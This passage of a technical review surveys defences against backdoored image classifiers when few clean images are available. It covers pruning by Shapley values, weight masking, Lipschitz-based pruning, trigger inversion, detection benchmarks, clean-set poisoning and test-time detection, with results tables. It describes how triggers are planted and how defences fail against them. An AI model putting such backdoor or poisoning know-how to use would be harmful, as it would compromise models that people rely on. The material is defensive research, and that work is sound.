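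The other shortcut, $\epsilon$-greedy sampling, measures the important neurons more often. The first 30 orders are fully random. After that, each next neuron comes from those ranked highest so far with probability $1-\epsilon$ and from the rest with probability $\epsilon$. Guan and colleagues set $\epsilon$ to 0.5 for ten orders and then to 0.3. The top-ranked neurons therefore tend to come early in each order, before the ASR collapses. This distorts the values somewhat, because the average no longer covers all orders equally, but pruning only requires the ranking of the top neurons.

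Guan and colleagues checked the ranking from 50 orders sampled this way against a reference ranking calculated from 5,000 orders. Of the 50 neurons ranked highest in the smaller sample, 46 were in the reference's top 70. With T-MAB, an earlier sampling method, only 27 were.

### Reconstructing a trigger and pruning

To measure the ASR, the defender needs triggered images. Guan and colleagues make them by searching for a small patch that sends the clean images to a given class $c$. They stamp each image $x$ with a pattern $T$ through a mask $M$, which sets where and how strongly the pattern appears:

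$$x' = (1-M)\odot x + M\odot T$$

They then choose $M$ and $T$ to minimise

$$L_c(x') + \lambda\,\lVert M\rVert_1$$

where $L_c(x')$ is the classification loss when the label is $c$, and $\lVert M\rVert_1$ is the total size of the mask. They repeat the search for every class and take the class with the smallest mask as the attacker's target, since a backdoor provides a shortcut to that class.

With one image per class, the reconstructed patches appeared in roughly the right place but differed from the real triggers in shape and colour. They were also smaller, because the search penalises large masks.

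The defender stamps the reconstructed trigger on the clean images, estimates each neuron's Shapley value, deletes the highest-ranked neurons, and fine-tunes the network on the clean images. Guan and colleagues removed the backdoors by deleting about 1% of the neurons, while fine-pruning deleted about 25%. On GTSRB, reconstructing the triggers took about 11 minutes and estimating the Shapley values took about 10.

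### Shapley pruning with 1 to 300 images per class

The table shows six of Guan and colleagues' ten tests with one image per class. Each entry gives the ASR and then the clean accuracy, both in per cent. Neural Cleanse is an earlier method that reconstructs a trigger and then retrains the network on stamped images with correct labels. In the Trojan attack, the attacker designs the trigger to activate particular neurons.

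| Backdoor and dataset | Before repair | Fine-pruning | Neural Cleanse | Shapley pruning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BadNets, MNIST | 100 / 99.0 | 3.0 / 97.0 | 29.9 / 98.6 | 0.3 / 99.0 |
| BadNets, CIFAR-10 | 99.6 / 86.1 | 10.2 / 35.4 | 46.3 / 79.0 | 0.1 / 85.6 |
| BadNets, GTSRB | 99.6 / 97.0 | 6.2 / 96.3 | 4.8 / 96.7 | 0.5 / 96.9 |
| Trojan, GTSRB | 92.1 / 97.1 | 2.6 / 16.3 | 2.0 / 95.0 | 1.0 / 96.0 |
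| WaNet, GTSRB | 98.1 / 98.2 | 10.8 / 37.9 | 97.1 / 97.9 | 0.9 / 97.5 |
| Glasses as trigger, YouTubeFace | 100 / 98.4 | 0.1 / 90.7 | 64.3 / 98.5 | 0.6 / 95.9 |

In all ten tests, Shapley pruning left an ASR below 1% and lowered accuracy by at most 2.9 points. Fine-pruning also reached a low ASR in most tests, but in four of them accuracy fell below 40%, so the network was no longer usable.

The result for WaNet is surprising because a patch cannot reproduce a warp of the whole image. Guan and colleagues explain that even backdoors with a different trigger for each image rely on a few sensitive neurons. A rough imitation of the trigger seems to be enough to find these neurons. When they used the attacker's real trigger instead, accuracy was at most 1.3 points higher and the ASR changed by less than one point.

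The CIFAR-10 experiments also used larger clean sets, with 50 and 300 images per class for Shapley pruning and 50, 100 and 300 for fine-pruning. The results appear as curves without exact figures. Shapley pruning performed best with 300 images per class, but only slightly better than with one. Fine-pruning gained much more from extra images. With one image per class, its ASR fluctuated strongly as it deleted more neurons.

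Guan and colleagues attribute this to healthy neurons that ten images do not activate. Fine-pruning deletes some of these neurons along with the backdoor neurons, and fine-tuning on ten images cannot repair the damage.

### Adversarial weight masking

Chai and Chen's method, adversarial weight masking (AWM), also reconstructs a trigger, but it reduces individual weights instead of deleting neurons. It looks for masks that solve

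$$\min_{m\in[0,1]^d}\Big[\alpha\,L(x;\,m\odot\theta) + \beta\max_{\lVert\Delta\rVert_1\le\tau}L(x+\Delta;\,m\odot\theta) + \gamma\,\lVert m\rVert_1\Big]$$

Here $\theta$ contains the network's $d$ weights, $m$ contains one mask per weight, and $L$ is the average loss on the clean images with their correct labels. The pattern $\Delta$ is the same for every image, and $\tau$ limits the total change it makes to the pixels.

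AWM starts with every mask at 1 and $\Delta$ at zero. Each round uses ten steps to find a $\Delta$ that makes the network misclassify the clean images, then ten steps to adjust the masks. The first term of the loss preserves performance on ordinary images, the second makes the network resist $\Delta$, and the third pushes the masks towards zero. AWM then resets $\Delta$ and searches again, because reducing the weights may have removed one weakness and left another. It runs for 100 rounds. The search doesn't require a target class, because any pattern that causes errors counts.

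When Chai and Chen removed the limit $\tau$ in the tests with ten images, accuracy after repair fell from 74% to 55% for one backdoor, and the ASR rose from 10% to 37% for another. Without the limit, a pattern can become so large that it no longer resembles a trigger.

#### Soft masks and very small data sets

If ten images misrepresent a neuron's role, ANP may delete the neuron along with everything useful it does. AWM can reduce some of the neuron's weights, fully or partly, and leave others unchanged. It also needs no pruning threshold.

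AWM has a mask for every weight, which seems to conflict with Wu and Wang's view that ANP needs little data because it has few masks. However, a mask between 0 and 1 can shrink a weight but not enlarge it or reverse its sign, so AWM has much less freedom than fine-tuning.

Chai and Chen tested the parts of AWM separately with ten CIFAR-10 images, using a ResNet-18 and five backdoors. On average, ANP left an ASR of 36.5% and an accuracy of 60.5%. Replacing its neuron masks with soft masks on every weight reduced the ASR to 12.4% and raised accuracy to 66.8%. Searching for a trigger instead of disturbing the weights hardly changed the ASR but raised accuracy to 75.7%. The soft masks account for most of the backdoor removal, and the trigger search mainly helps preserve accuracy.

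#### AWM with 10 to 5,000 images

The next table shows averages for the full method on the same five backdoors.

| Clean images | Mean ASR (%) | Mean clean accuracy (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Before repair | 99.5 | 88.2 |
| 5,000 | 11.4 | 86.9 |
| 500 | 10.6 | 85.2 |
| 100 | 11.1 | 83.4 |
| 50 | 12.0 | 78.9 |
| 10 | 9.8 | 75.1 |

Chai and Chen expect an ASR of about 10% even from a CIFAR-10 network with no backdoor, and count removal as successful if the ASR is below 15%. On average, AWM therefore removed the backdoor equally well with any number of images. Accuracy fell steadily as the clean set shrank, to 13 points below its original level with ten images. Removing the backdoor took less data than preserving accuracy, as it did with ANP at 50 images.

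(Shapley pruning's lower ASR on CIFAR-10 does not mean a more thorough removal, because Guan and colleagues must have left out images of the target class.)

On a small VGG network, AWM removed a backdoor whose faint trigger alters only a few pixels when it had 5,000 images, but left an ASR of 21% with 500 and 45% with 50. On GTSRB, with one image per class (43 images), ResNet-18 lost an average of only 2.7 points of accuracy over five single-target backdoors. An all-to-all backdoor was harder to remove, and accuracy fell by 11 points.

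Chai and Chen also tried to defeat their own method by planting three triggers in one network, since AWM reconstructs only one pattern at a time. After repair with ten images, each trigger had an ASR between 10% and 16%. They report a combined rate of 8.5% for images on which at least one trigger works, but this can't be right, because it is lower than each trigger's separate rate.

### Replacing the missing images

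A defender with no images can try to recover some from the network. Guan and colleagues do this using batch normalisation, a common type of layer that stores the mean and variance of its inputs from training. They start from an artificial image and adjust its pixels so that, as closely as possible, the network assigns the image to a chosen class, the activations match the stored means and variances, and the image is reasonably smooth. An attacker usually poisons only a small part of the training data, so the stored values mostly describe clean images.

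Shapley pruning then uses the recovered images in place of real ones. At first, this reduced accuracy more than using real images did, because the recovered images differ from real ones. Guan and colleagues therefore calculate separate Shapley values for each neuron's contribution to the ASR and to accuracy. They delete only neurons that rank high for the ASR and low for accuracy.

With no real images, this version reduced the ASR of a BadNets backdoor from 100% to 0.9% on both CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100. Accuracy fell by 3.5 points on CIFAR-10 and 2.6 on CIFAR-100. For the Trojan backdoor on GTSRB, accuracy fell by 0.9 points, slightly less than with one real image per class. This may be because the version for real images did not use the second ranking.

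The comparison with fine-pruning on CIFAR-100 is doubtful because Guan and colleagues report the same figures for fine-pruning (35.39% accuracy and 10.19% ASR) as in their CIFAR-10 test with ten images. One of the two entries is probably a copying error. The recovery method also requires a network with batch normalisation, because the images have to match the means and variances stored in those layers.

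### Finding backdoor neurons from the weights alone

*Data-free Backdoor Removal based on Channel Lipschitzness* (Zheng, Tang and colleagues, 2022) introduces channel-Lipschitz pruning (CLP), which uses neither real images nor substitutes for them. CLP is based on the reasoning that, because a small trigger has a large effect, a backdoor neuron should be unusually sensitive to small changes in the image.

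The Lipschitz constant of a function measures this sensitivity. It is the largest possible ratio between a change in the output and the change in the input that caused it. Calculating it exactly for a neuron is difficult, but the weights give an upper bound. For neuron $k$ in layer $l$,

$$\mathrm{Lip}\big(F_k^{(l)}\big) \le \sigma\big(W_k^{(l)}\big)\prod_{i=1}^{l-1}\sigma\big(W^{(i)}\big)$$

where $F_k^{(l)}$ is the function from the image to the neuron's output, and $\sigma(W)$ is the largest factor by which the weights $W$ can stretch their input. The product covers all earlier layers and is the same for every neuron in layer $l$, so CLP only compares the values of $\sigma(W_k^{(l)})$. It deletes the neurons for which

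$$\sigma\big(W_k^{(l)}\big) > \mu^{(l)} + u\,s^{(l)}$$

where $\mu^{(l)}$ and $s^{(l)}$ are the mean and standard deviation within the layer. If the mean is 2 and the standard deviation is 0.5, setting $u = 3$ deletes every neuron with a value above 3.5. For a CIFAR-10 ResNet-18, the whole procedure took less than three seconds on an ordinary processor.

Zheng and colleagues tested the idea on a network with a BadNets backdoor, using the real trigger to measure how much it changed each neuron's activation (the trigger-activated change, or TAC). In several layers, a few neurons changed far more than the rest, and most of these also had an unusually high bound.

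CLP reduced the average ASR of seven backdoors on CIFAR-10 from 98.7% to 2.8% and lowered accuracy by 0.7 points. On Tiny-ImageNet, it reduced the average ASR from 97.5% to 1.9% and lowered accuracy by one point. With 1,000 clean images, ANP left an average ASR of 17.6% on Tiny-ImageNet. With 500 images, it left 18.2% on CIFAR-10, but that comparison may contain errors because Zheng and colleagues list identical ASR and accuracy for ANP and another method, NAD, on three of the seven backdoors.

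#### Where CLP fails

CLP has one setting, $u$, whose best value depends on the network. Zheng and colleagues used 3 for CIFAR-10 and 5 for Tiny-ImageNet. For a VGG-16 on CIFAR-10, the best value was about 9, which did not work on other architectures. They recommend a value between 3 and 4 for general use. A clean-label backdoor had the narrowest range of workable values, possibly because its neurons were less sensitive than those of other backdoors. At a training poisoning rate of 1%, it still had an ASR of about 10% after CLP.

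CLP also does not test whether a backdoor exists, so it deletes every neuron above the limit even in a clean network. An attacker who controls training could presumably keep the backdoor neurons' weights within the normal range, so that none of them exceeds the limit.

More recent work has found further problems with CLP. *Robust Backdoor Removal by Reconstructing Trigger-Activated Changes in Latent Representation* argues that CLP and ANP often rank neurons differently from a ranking by actual TAC. *Secure Transfer Learning* (2025) tests CLP on networks that combine a pre-trained encoder, which turns images into features, with a classifier trained on new data. The backdoor may come from the encoder, the new data or both. The researchers applied CLP to the relevant part of the network, but no value of $u$ gave both a low ASR and high accuracy.

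#### Random noise in place of images

Deleting neurons often harms accuracy, and a defender without images cannot fine-tune the network afterwards. Lin, Liu and colleagues (2024), in *Fusing Pruned and Backdoored Models*, note that pruning without fine-tuning can lower accuracy by more than ten points. Their method therefore recovers the lost accuracy from the backdoored network.

Lin and colleagues' method first feeds the network random noise with random labels and applies gradient ascent, as ULRL does with clean images. They found that the neurons whose weights change most are often those that change most when the ascent uses triggered images. The method deletes the top-ranked neurons, matches the remaining ones to similar neurons in the original network, and takes a weighted average of the two sets of weights. The averaging restores useful weights but also brings back a weakened version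 of the backdoor. Lin and colleagues report that the method defended against seven attacks on three datasets. The defender still has to choose how many neurons to delete and how much each network counts in the average.

### Ten images compared with none

*Mitigating Backdoors within Deep Neural Networks in Datalimited Configuration* (Hashemifar, Parsa and Zakeri-Nasrabadi, 2023) retested AWM and ANP with ten CIFAR-10 images and compared them with CLP. The tests used a ResNet-18 and four backdoors: BadNets, Blended, Trojan and a clean-label attack.

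| Method | Images | Mean ASR (%) | Mean clean accuracy (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before repair | – | 99.9 | 93.4 |
| ANP | 10 | 50.2 | 78.7 |
| AWM | 10 | 39.1 | 76.6 |
| CLP | 0 | 6.5 | 87.5 |
| Hashemifar and colleagues' method | 10 | 2.4 | 89.1 |

In Hashemifar and colleagues' tests, AWM reduced the ASR of Blended and Trojan to below 10% but left it at 65% for BadNets and 75% for the clean-label backdoor. Chai and Chen had reported 9% for BadNets with the same number of images. The cause of the difference is unclear. Hashemifar and colleagues trained their networks at a poisoning rate of 1% rather than 5%, and they were testing AWM as a competitor to their own method. They did not test Shapley pruning, so their results can't be used to check Guan and colleagues' figures.

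Their own method multiplies CLP's weight-based score by a factor calculated from the ten images. This factor is high for neurons that strongly affect the loss, activate weakly, and behave differently from the rest of their layer. On its own, each of these three measures either left an ASR near 50% or reduced accuracy to 68%. The weight-based score alone worked much better, and adding the ten images lowered the ASR by another four points and raised accuracy by 1.6 points.

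In these tests, ten images were more useful for refining a ranking derived from the weights than for producing a ranking on their own. Shapley pruning may do better with ten images because it stamps a reconstructed trigger on them, which shows how neurons respond to something like the attack.

### Choosing settings and checking the repair

Even with a good ranking, the defender must still decide how many neurons to delete. For their own method, Hashemifar and colleagues used a threshold like CLP's $u$ and chose its value from experiments with triggered images. A threshold of 3 worked best against Blended, while 4 left both the Blended and BadNets backdoors intact.

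A defender could instead prune as far as clean accuracy allows. *TARE* tested this rule with ANP, using the largest pruning that kept accuracy on the defender's own data within two points of its original level. The rule removed the backdoor from only 3 of 14 models and left an average ASR of 51%. It cannot be applied with ten images, because one more error lowers the measured accuracy by ten points.

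Shapley pruning gives the defender a little more information, since they can keep deleting neurons until the reconstructed trigger stops working. But this tests only the reconstructed trigger, and on the same images used to reconstruct it.

Ten images are also too few to measure how much accuracy a network loses in a repair. A network with AWM's average accuracy of 75% would classify seven or eight of ten new images correctly, compared with about nine before the repair. Even classifying all ten correctly would be compatible with a true accuracy as low as 74%.

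## Detecting a backdoored model with few samples, and checking that clean samples are clean

Applying a backdoor removal method to a clean model can make it less accurate, so it helps to check first whether the model has a backdoor. But most detection methods also need clean samples, and a few poisoned images among them can make both detection and removal fail.

### Looking for an unusually small trigger

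Trigger inversion, which means reconstructing a trigger as Shapley pruning does, can also show whether a network has a backdoor. For each class, Neural Cleanse (2019) searches for the smallest change that makes the network assign images of other classes to that class. It then checks whether one class needs a much smaller change than the rest, which would point to a backdoor (*Towards A Critical Evaluation of Robustness for Deep Learning Backdoor Countermeasures*, 2022).

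This check needs a definition of "much smaller". If $s_k$ is the size of the change for class $k$, the anomaly index is

$$A_k = \frac{|s_k - \mathrm{median}(s)|}{1.4826 \cdot \mathrm{median}\big(|s - \mathrm{median}(s)|\big)}$$

The factor 1.4826 makes the denominator comparable to a standard deviation. Medians are useful because one extreme class hardly moves them. Suppose the changes for ten classes cover 25, 82, 88, 90, 94, 96, 100, 103, 107 and 112 pixels. The median is 95 and the median distance from it is 7.5, so the first class has an index of about 6.3. No other class exceeds 1.6. With a common cut-off of 2, the defender would conclude that the network is backdoored and that the first class is the target.

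A clean network with many classes can easily meet that cut-off by chance. If the sizes in a clean network were independent and normally distributed, at least one would fall two standard deviations below the average about 21% of the time with ten classes and about 63% of the time with 43.

The clean images matter because a single change has to work on all of them. A tiny change to one image can often make even a clean network predict any class. With very few images, the search may find small changes for every class, so the target class no longer stands out.

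Using more images does not fix some detection failures. *Pick your Poison* (2023) reports cases on CIFAR-10 and ImageNet in which Neural Cleanse found a highly successful pattern for every class, including those without a backdoor. One CIFAR-10 pattern looked like an actual airplane, so "airplane" was a reasonable classification. The search can also get stuck on a poor solution and miss a simple patch.

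Guo and colleagues point out that Neural Cleanse also assumes the trigger works on images from any class. Like the TAC method, it may miss all-to-all attacks, which have no single target class. The *Trojans in Artificial Intelligence (TrojAI) Final Report* (2026), which covers a series of detection competitions, says that trigger inversion performed acceptably in more than half of the rounds but could struggle when several triggers led to the same class.

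### Detection with one to five images per class

*Practical Detection of Trojan Neural Networks* (Wang, Zhang and colleagues, 2020) describes a method that does not rely on the size of the change. For each class $k$, the method first finds one shared change that alters the network's predictions for all images outside $k$ but not for images in $k$. It then finds, for each image outside $k$, a separate small change that makes the network classify that image as $k$.

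If $k$ is the target class, both searches are likely to exploit the backdoor, and the altered images should produce similar activations inside the network. For other classes, the two searches have no common shortcut. The method measures the similarity for image $x_i$ as

$$v_i^{(k)} = \cos\Big(r\big(\hat{x}_i(u^{(k)})\big),\; r\big(\hat{x}_i(s^{(k,i)})\big)\Big)$$

where $\hat{x}_i(u^{(k)})$ is the image after the shared change, $\hat{x}_i(s^{(k,i)})$ is the image after its own change, and $r$ gives the activations in the layer just before the last. The median over the images is the score for class $k$. A score above a threshold means that the network is backdoored and $k$ is the target.

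Wang and colleagues report many results as an AUC (area under the curve), the probability that a randomly chosen backdoored network scores higher than a randomly chosen clean one. An AUC of 0.5 is equivalent to guessing, and 1 is perfect separation. On CIFAR-10, the AUC was 0.96 with one image per class (10 in total), 0.98 with two (20) and 1 with five (50).

They also compared the method with Neural Cleanse on 85 backdoored and 85 clean networks. They used five images per class for CIFAR-10 and for a nine-class subset of ImageNet, and two per class for GTSRB.

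| Method and decision rule | Backdoored networks detected | Clean networks passed |
|---|---|---|
| Shared and per-image changes, threshold 0.7 | 82 of 85 | 84 of 85 |
| Shared and per-image changes, anomaly index | 74 of 85 | 67 of 85 |
| Neural Cleanse, anomaly index | 48 of 85 | 54 of 85 |

The second row is the fairer comparison with Neural Cleanse, because a defender with one suspect network has no collection of clean and backdoored networks to show that 0.7 works well. The anomaly index needs no such collection, but using it made the method wrongly flag 18 clean networks instead of one.

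Detection also became harder when the attacker poisoned less of the training data, because a weaker backdoor offers less of a shortcut for either search to find. When the poisoning rate dropped from 10% to 0.5%, the average ASR fell from 99% to 30% and the AUC fell from 0.99 to 0.82.

#### Detection from random noise

Wang and colleagues' second detector uses no real images. It starts with random noise and searches for a small patch that most activates the neurons in the second-to-last layer. The search can concentrate on whichever neurons respond most, which in a backdoored network are often those that respond to the trigger. The detector then measures how much the patch raises the network's score for each class.

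In one example with ten inputs, the target class's score rose by at least 600, while no class in a clean network gained more than 10. Over ten backdoored and ten clean networks, the AUC was 0.99 with either noise or real images. For a clean-label attack, the AUC was 0.92 over 40 networks. At the 0.5% poisoning rate, it dropped to 0.70, below the 0.82 of the detector that uses clean images.

### Detection in larger tests

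These scores did not carry over to a larger and more varied collection of models. In *Lightweight and Fast Backdoor Model Detection*, Yu, Fang and colleagues (2026) tested several detectors on 1,200 backdoored and 210 clean image classifiers, spanning four datasets, twelve network designs and ten attacks. The table gives the percentage of each group that each detector flagged as backdoored.

| Detector | Data from the defender | Backdoored models flagged | Clean models flagged |
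|---|---|---|---|
| Neural Cleanse | Training set | 45.3 (see below) | 13.8 |
| Wang and colleagues' data-free detector | None | 22.4 | 10.5 |
| Average weight in the last layer | None | 64.1 | 11.4 |
| BARBIE | None | 87.9 | 59.0 |
| DFBScanner | None | 97.2 | 1.0 |

The Neural Cleanse figure contains an error somewhere, because the detection rates that Yu and colleagues list for the four datasets work out to 700 of 1,200 models, or 58.3%. Whichever figure is right, Neural Cleanse missed at least four in ten backdoors even with access to the training set. It found every patch backdoor on MNIST but failed against more complex triggers, so its main problem in this test was the kind of trigger it looks for rather than a lack of images.

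The data-free detector's drop from an AUC of 0.99 to a detection rate of 22% has several possible causes. Wang and colleagues tested it on far fewer networks and mainly with visible patches or watermarks. Also, an AUC measures only how well the scores rank the models, while a detection rate depends on the threshold as well. Yu and colleagues tuned the thresholds of several older detectors for each combination of dataset and network design, so their choice of thresholds did not put the older detectors at a disadvantage.

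DFBScanner, Yu and colleagues' method, examines only the weights and biases of the last layer. Training on poisoned images tends to increase the target class's weights, but some backdoors increase its bias or change the spread of its weights instead. DFBScanner therefore combines up to 62 measures and compares the result with the average for clean models. This takes about a millisecond per model, whereas Neural Cleanse takes more than six minutes on CIFAR-10 and more than a day on Tiny-ImageNet.

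DFBScanner needs no images to inspect a model, but Yu and colleagues used 160 clean and 864 backdoored models to choose its measures and thresholds. A defender would need a similar collection for each dataset and network design, and training those models takes far more data than the few images other detectors require.

False alarms are also a bigger problem than they appear from the table. On a larger set of 4,320 backdoored and 382 clean models, DFBScanner again found 97.2% of the backdoors but flagged 4.2% of the clean models. If 10 of 1,000 downloaded models had a backdoor, DFBScanner would flag about 10 backdoored models and 41 clean ones at these rates, so four out of five flagged models would be clean.

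#### Searching for a trigger without access to the weights

*DeBackdoor* (Popovic, Sadeghi and colleagues, 2025) addresses the case where a defender can run a model but not inspect it. It uses a small clean set, which *Architectural Backdoors in Deep Learning* (2025) puts at less than 1% of the training data. For CIFAR-10, this would be fewer than 500 images.

DeBackdoor tries out triggers and keeps changing them to raise their ASR on the clean images. With few images, the ASR is a poor guide because it moves in jumps. On 50 images, it changes only when a whole image switches class, which adds two points at once. DeBackdoor therefore uses a smooth substitute:

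$$\mathrm{cASR} = \frac{1}{b}\sum_{x} \frac{1}{1 + e^{-\lambda\,\delta(x)}}$$

Here $b$ is the number of clean images, $\delta(x)$ is the target class's probability minus the highest probability of any other class when the trigger is added to image $x$, and $\lambda$ controls how closely the result follows the ordinary ASR. A trigger that moves an image closer to the target class now scores higher even if the prediction doesn't change.

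The search sometimes accepts a worse trigger, mostly in its early steps, to avoid settling too early on a mediocre one. The method evaluates each class by its own cASR rather than by comparison with other classes, so it can detect all-to-all backdoors, using clean images from one class at a time.

Popovic and colleagues report an AUC of 1 for Blended, WaNet and a faint-noise attack called LIRA on every dataset they tested. For patches, the AUC was 1 on CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100 and GTSRB but 0.9 on MNIST. Some MNIST triggers measured 10 by 10 pixels in a 28-by-28 image, which is large enough to change one digit into another. A search that allows patches this large can also find one that makes a clean network classify other digits as an 8, so the clean network looks backdoored.

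A detector with a perfect AUC can still misclassify a model if the threshold is wrong. For WaNet, Popovic and colleagues flagged a model if its cASR exceeded 95%. The single-target LIRA models on CIFAR-10 averaged 75%, so this threshold would miss at least some of them, even though they all scored higher than the clean models. The defender also has to guess the type of trigger, such as a patch, a blend or a warp, before searching for it.

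Other recent work uses similar amounts of data. *No Trust Issues Here* (2025) describes a contest in which detectors received clean samples equal to 1% of the training set. MM-BD, the method that the contestants built on, was only about 60% accurate. *CLIP-Inspector* (2026) works on CLIP, a model that matches images with text, and reconstructs a trigger for each class from about 1,000 unlabelled images that need not resemble the training data.

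### How a few poisoned images spoil a clean set

A defender who picks clean samples from an untrusted dataset may also pick some of the attacker's images. *META-SIFT* (Zeng, Pan and colleagues, 2022) measured the damage by putting poisoned images into the clean sets of five defences.

| Defence and its purpose | Poisoned images in the clean set | Measure | Clean set without poison | Clean set with poison |
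|---|---|---|---|---|
| Frequency detector, finds poisoned images | 1 of 100 | Poisoned images found | 99.95% | 3.1% |
| MNTD, detects backdoored models | 10 of 1,000 | AUC | 0.999 | 0.628 |
| I-BAU, removes backdoors | 8 of 1,000 | ASR after repair | 12.6% | 81.8% |
| Neural Cleanse, used for removal | 30 of 1,000 | ASR after repair | 18.8% | 62.7% |
| MW-Net, trains despite wrong labels | 20 of 100 | Accuracy | 91.2% | 81.8% |

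Zeng and colleagues summarise this as performance dropping dramatically with less than 1% poison, but tolerance varies between defences. I-BAU failed at 0.8%, while Neural Cleanse still had some effect at 3%. The poisoned images for MW-Net had wrong labels but no trigger.

Like Neural Cleanse, I-BAU retrains the network on stamped images with correct labels. A poisoned image in the set trains the network to do the opposite, because it combines the real trigger with the attacker's label. I-BAU stamps fewer images, so each poisoned one has more influence. ANP was not among the five defences, but it could have the same weakness, because deleting the backdoor neurons would raise the loss on any poisoned image in the clean set.

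### Drawing a clean set at random

Suppose that a defender draws $n$ images at random from a large training set in which 1% are poisoned. The chance that none of them is poisoned is

$$P(\text{no poison}) = 0.99^n$$

If 1% of the training set is poisoned, 50 randomly drawn images have about a 61% chance of all being clean. For 500 images, the chance falls to about 0.7%, and the defender should expect about five poisoned images. For a 95% chance that all 500 are clean, at most about 0.01% of the training set can be poisoned, which is five images in CIFAR-10's training set.

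A smaller set is more likely to be free of poison, but a single poisoned image makes up a larger share of it. A set of 50 would contain poison 39% of the time, and the share would then be at least 2%, more than twice the level at which I-BAU failed. Drawing 1,000 images doesn't solve the problem, because about 78% of the time at least eight of them, or 0.8%, would be poisoned.

### Checking the images by eye

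Zeng and colleagues asked 48 professional data labellers to find the poisoned images in sets of 1,000 CIFAR-10 images, each with 100 poisoned. For attacks that add a trigger and change the label, the labellers missed 10.8% of the poisoned images on average. Across all attacks, they rejected about 9% of the clean ones. At these rates, about 11 poisoned and 820 clean images would remain, so the poison share would fall from 10% to 1.3%, which is still more than I-BAU tolerated.

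When attacks left the labels correct, the labellers missed over 86% of the poisoned images. They could not rely on a mismatch between image and label, and did hardly better than choosing images at random.

Existing automatic filters were unreliable too. Zeng and colleagues used five of them to choose the 100 most normal-looking images in each class, and several sometimes did worse than random selection. Against a clean-label attack called Narcissus, one filter selected only poisoned images for the target class.

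### Selecting clean images with Meta-Sift

Zeng and colleagues' own method, Meta-Sift, relies on a network trained only on clean images having high loss on poisoned ones. If a poisoned image has a false label, the network has not learned to predict that label. The method therefore searches for a split of the training set in which a network trained on one part has the highest possible loss on the other.

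Trying every division is impossible, so Meta-Sift gives each image $z_i$ a weight $v_i$ between 0 and 1 and solves

$$\max_v \sum_i (1-v_i)\,L\big(\theta^*(v), z_i\big) \quad \text{where} \quad \theta^*(v) = \arg\min_\theta \sum_i v_i\,L(\theta, z_i)$$

The network $\theta^*(v)$ learns mainly from images with high weights, and the outer sum measures its loss mainly on images with low weights. Poisoned images should end up with low weights. Meta-Sift avoids adjusting tens of thousands of weights separately by training a small second network that calculates an image's weight from its loss.

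Training takes two passes through the data. The first gives the classifier a start, and the second adjusts both networks. Meta-Sift repeats this several times with different random seeds. It slightly crops, rotates and blurs the images before scoring them, then averages the weights and keeps the highest-weighted images in each class.

On CIFAR-10, Zeng and colleagues used Meta-Sift to select 1,000 images, 100 per class, or 2% of the training set. None was poisoned in any of the twelve attack settings. On GTSRB, Meta-Sift could select about 2,000 images, or 5% of the data, with high precision. For larger selections, precision depended on the attack. Meta-Sift separated BadNets images almost perfectly from the rest but was less precise against Narcissus, which leaves the labels of poisoned images correct.

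With 1,000 GTSRB images selected by Meta-Sift, I-BAU reduced the ASR of a BadNets backdoor to 10.7%, compared with 12.6% using a clean set and 96.6% using a random selection from the poisoned data. Zeng and colleagues suspect that Meta-Sift tends to select particularly typical images, which help to reconstruct the trigger more accurately.

The Meta-Sift paper also tests an attack that adds faint noise to the poisoned images to raise their weights. One version did raise them, but the 1,000 images with the highest weights still contained no poison. Meta-Sift requires that fewer than half of the images in each class are poisoned, and it needs enough data to train a classifier, so a defender who has only a downloaded model and 50 images of uncertain origin cannot use it.

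## Removing a backdoor with an unlabelled batch of clean and triggered inputs

Poisoned images can ruin a clean set, but they also contain the attacker's real trigger, which Neural Cleanse and Shapley pruning can only approximate. A defender who keeps the images sent to a deployed model may therefore have some that contain the trigger, although they are unlabelled and mixed with ordinary images.

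In *Backdoor Defense via Test-Time Detecting and Repairing*, Guan, Liang and He (2024) remove a backdoor using an unlabelled batch of clean and triggered images. Their method, Test-Time Backdoor Defense (TTBD), ranks the images by how likely they are to contain a trigger, then uses the top-ranked ones to find and delete the backdoor neurons. The standard batch had 100 images, ten of them triggered. They also varied both numbers, so their results show fairly directly how the make-up of a batch affects removal.

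### TeCo: corrupting an image until the prediction changes

TTBD can use either of two detectors. Liu, Li and colleagues (2023) introduced the older one, TeCo, in *Detecting Backdoors During the Inference Stage Based on Corruption Robustness Consistency*. TeCo needs only the model's predicted class for each image, so it works without clean images or access to the weights.

TeCo makes distorted copies of an image with 15 kinds of corruption, such as noise and blur, at five levels of severity. For each corruption $k$, it records the lowest severity $L_k$ that changes the prediction, or 6 if no severity does. The image's score is the standard deviation of these numbers:

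$$\mathrm{TeCo}(x) = \mathrm{std}(L_1, L_2, \ldots, L_{15})$$

Most corruptions usually change a model's prediction for a clean image at a similar severity. For a triggered image, the prediction depends on whether the trigger survives, and some corruptions destroy the trigger at very low severity while others leave it working. For example, if five corruptions change the prediction for a clean image at severities 3, 4, 3, 3 and 4, the standard deviation is about 0.5. If they change the prediction for a triggered image at severities 1, 6, 6, 2 and 6, the standard deviation is about 2.2.

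Liu and colleagues tested TeCo on seven attacks, five datasets and four network designs. The average AUC for separating triggered images from clean ones was 0.94. The lowest was 0.68, for BadNets on a small vision transformer trained on CIFAR-10. With a threshold of 1 for every attack, TeCo classified about 79% of the images correctly.

Later tests found larger gaps. Guan, Liang and He measured an AUC of about 0.5 on VGG networks, which is no better than guessing. In *From Internal Diagnosis to External Auditing*, Xu, Yang and colleagues (2026) ran TeCo against eleven attacks on a CIFAR-10 PreAct-ResNet18, and 29.5% of triggered images still succeeded on average. For WaNet, the figure was 99%, although Liu and colleagues had reported an AUC of 0.915 for that attack with the same network design and dataset. The two tests poisoned different shares of the training data (5% and 10%), and one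 depended on a threshold, but it is unclear whether this explains the discrepancy.

TeCo is also slow because it may have to run the model on 75 distorted copies of each image. This matters more for a live service that checks every input than for a defender who analyses one batch of 100 images.

### DDP: pruning a network and counting changed predictions

Guan, Liang and He developed a second detector, detection during pruning (DDP), because TeCo failed on VGG. DDP needs access to the network's neurons and tests one image at a time.

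For image $x$, DDP finds the neurons that the image activates most strongly. It prunes those that have a low Shapley value for the batch as a whole, which spares neurons that many images need. It then runs all $n$ images in the batch through the pruned network and calculates the prediction change score (PCS):

$$\mathrm{PCS}(x) = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\mathbf{1}\big[\hat{y}_i^{(x)} \neq \hat{y}_i\big]$$

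Here $\hat{y}_i$ is the original network's prediction for image $i$, and $\hat{y}_i^{(x)}$ is the prediction after pruning the neurons chosen for $x$. The indicator $\mathbf{1}$ is 1 if the two predictions differ and 0 if they agree.

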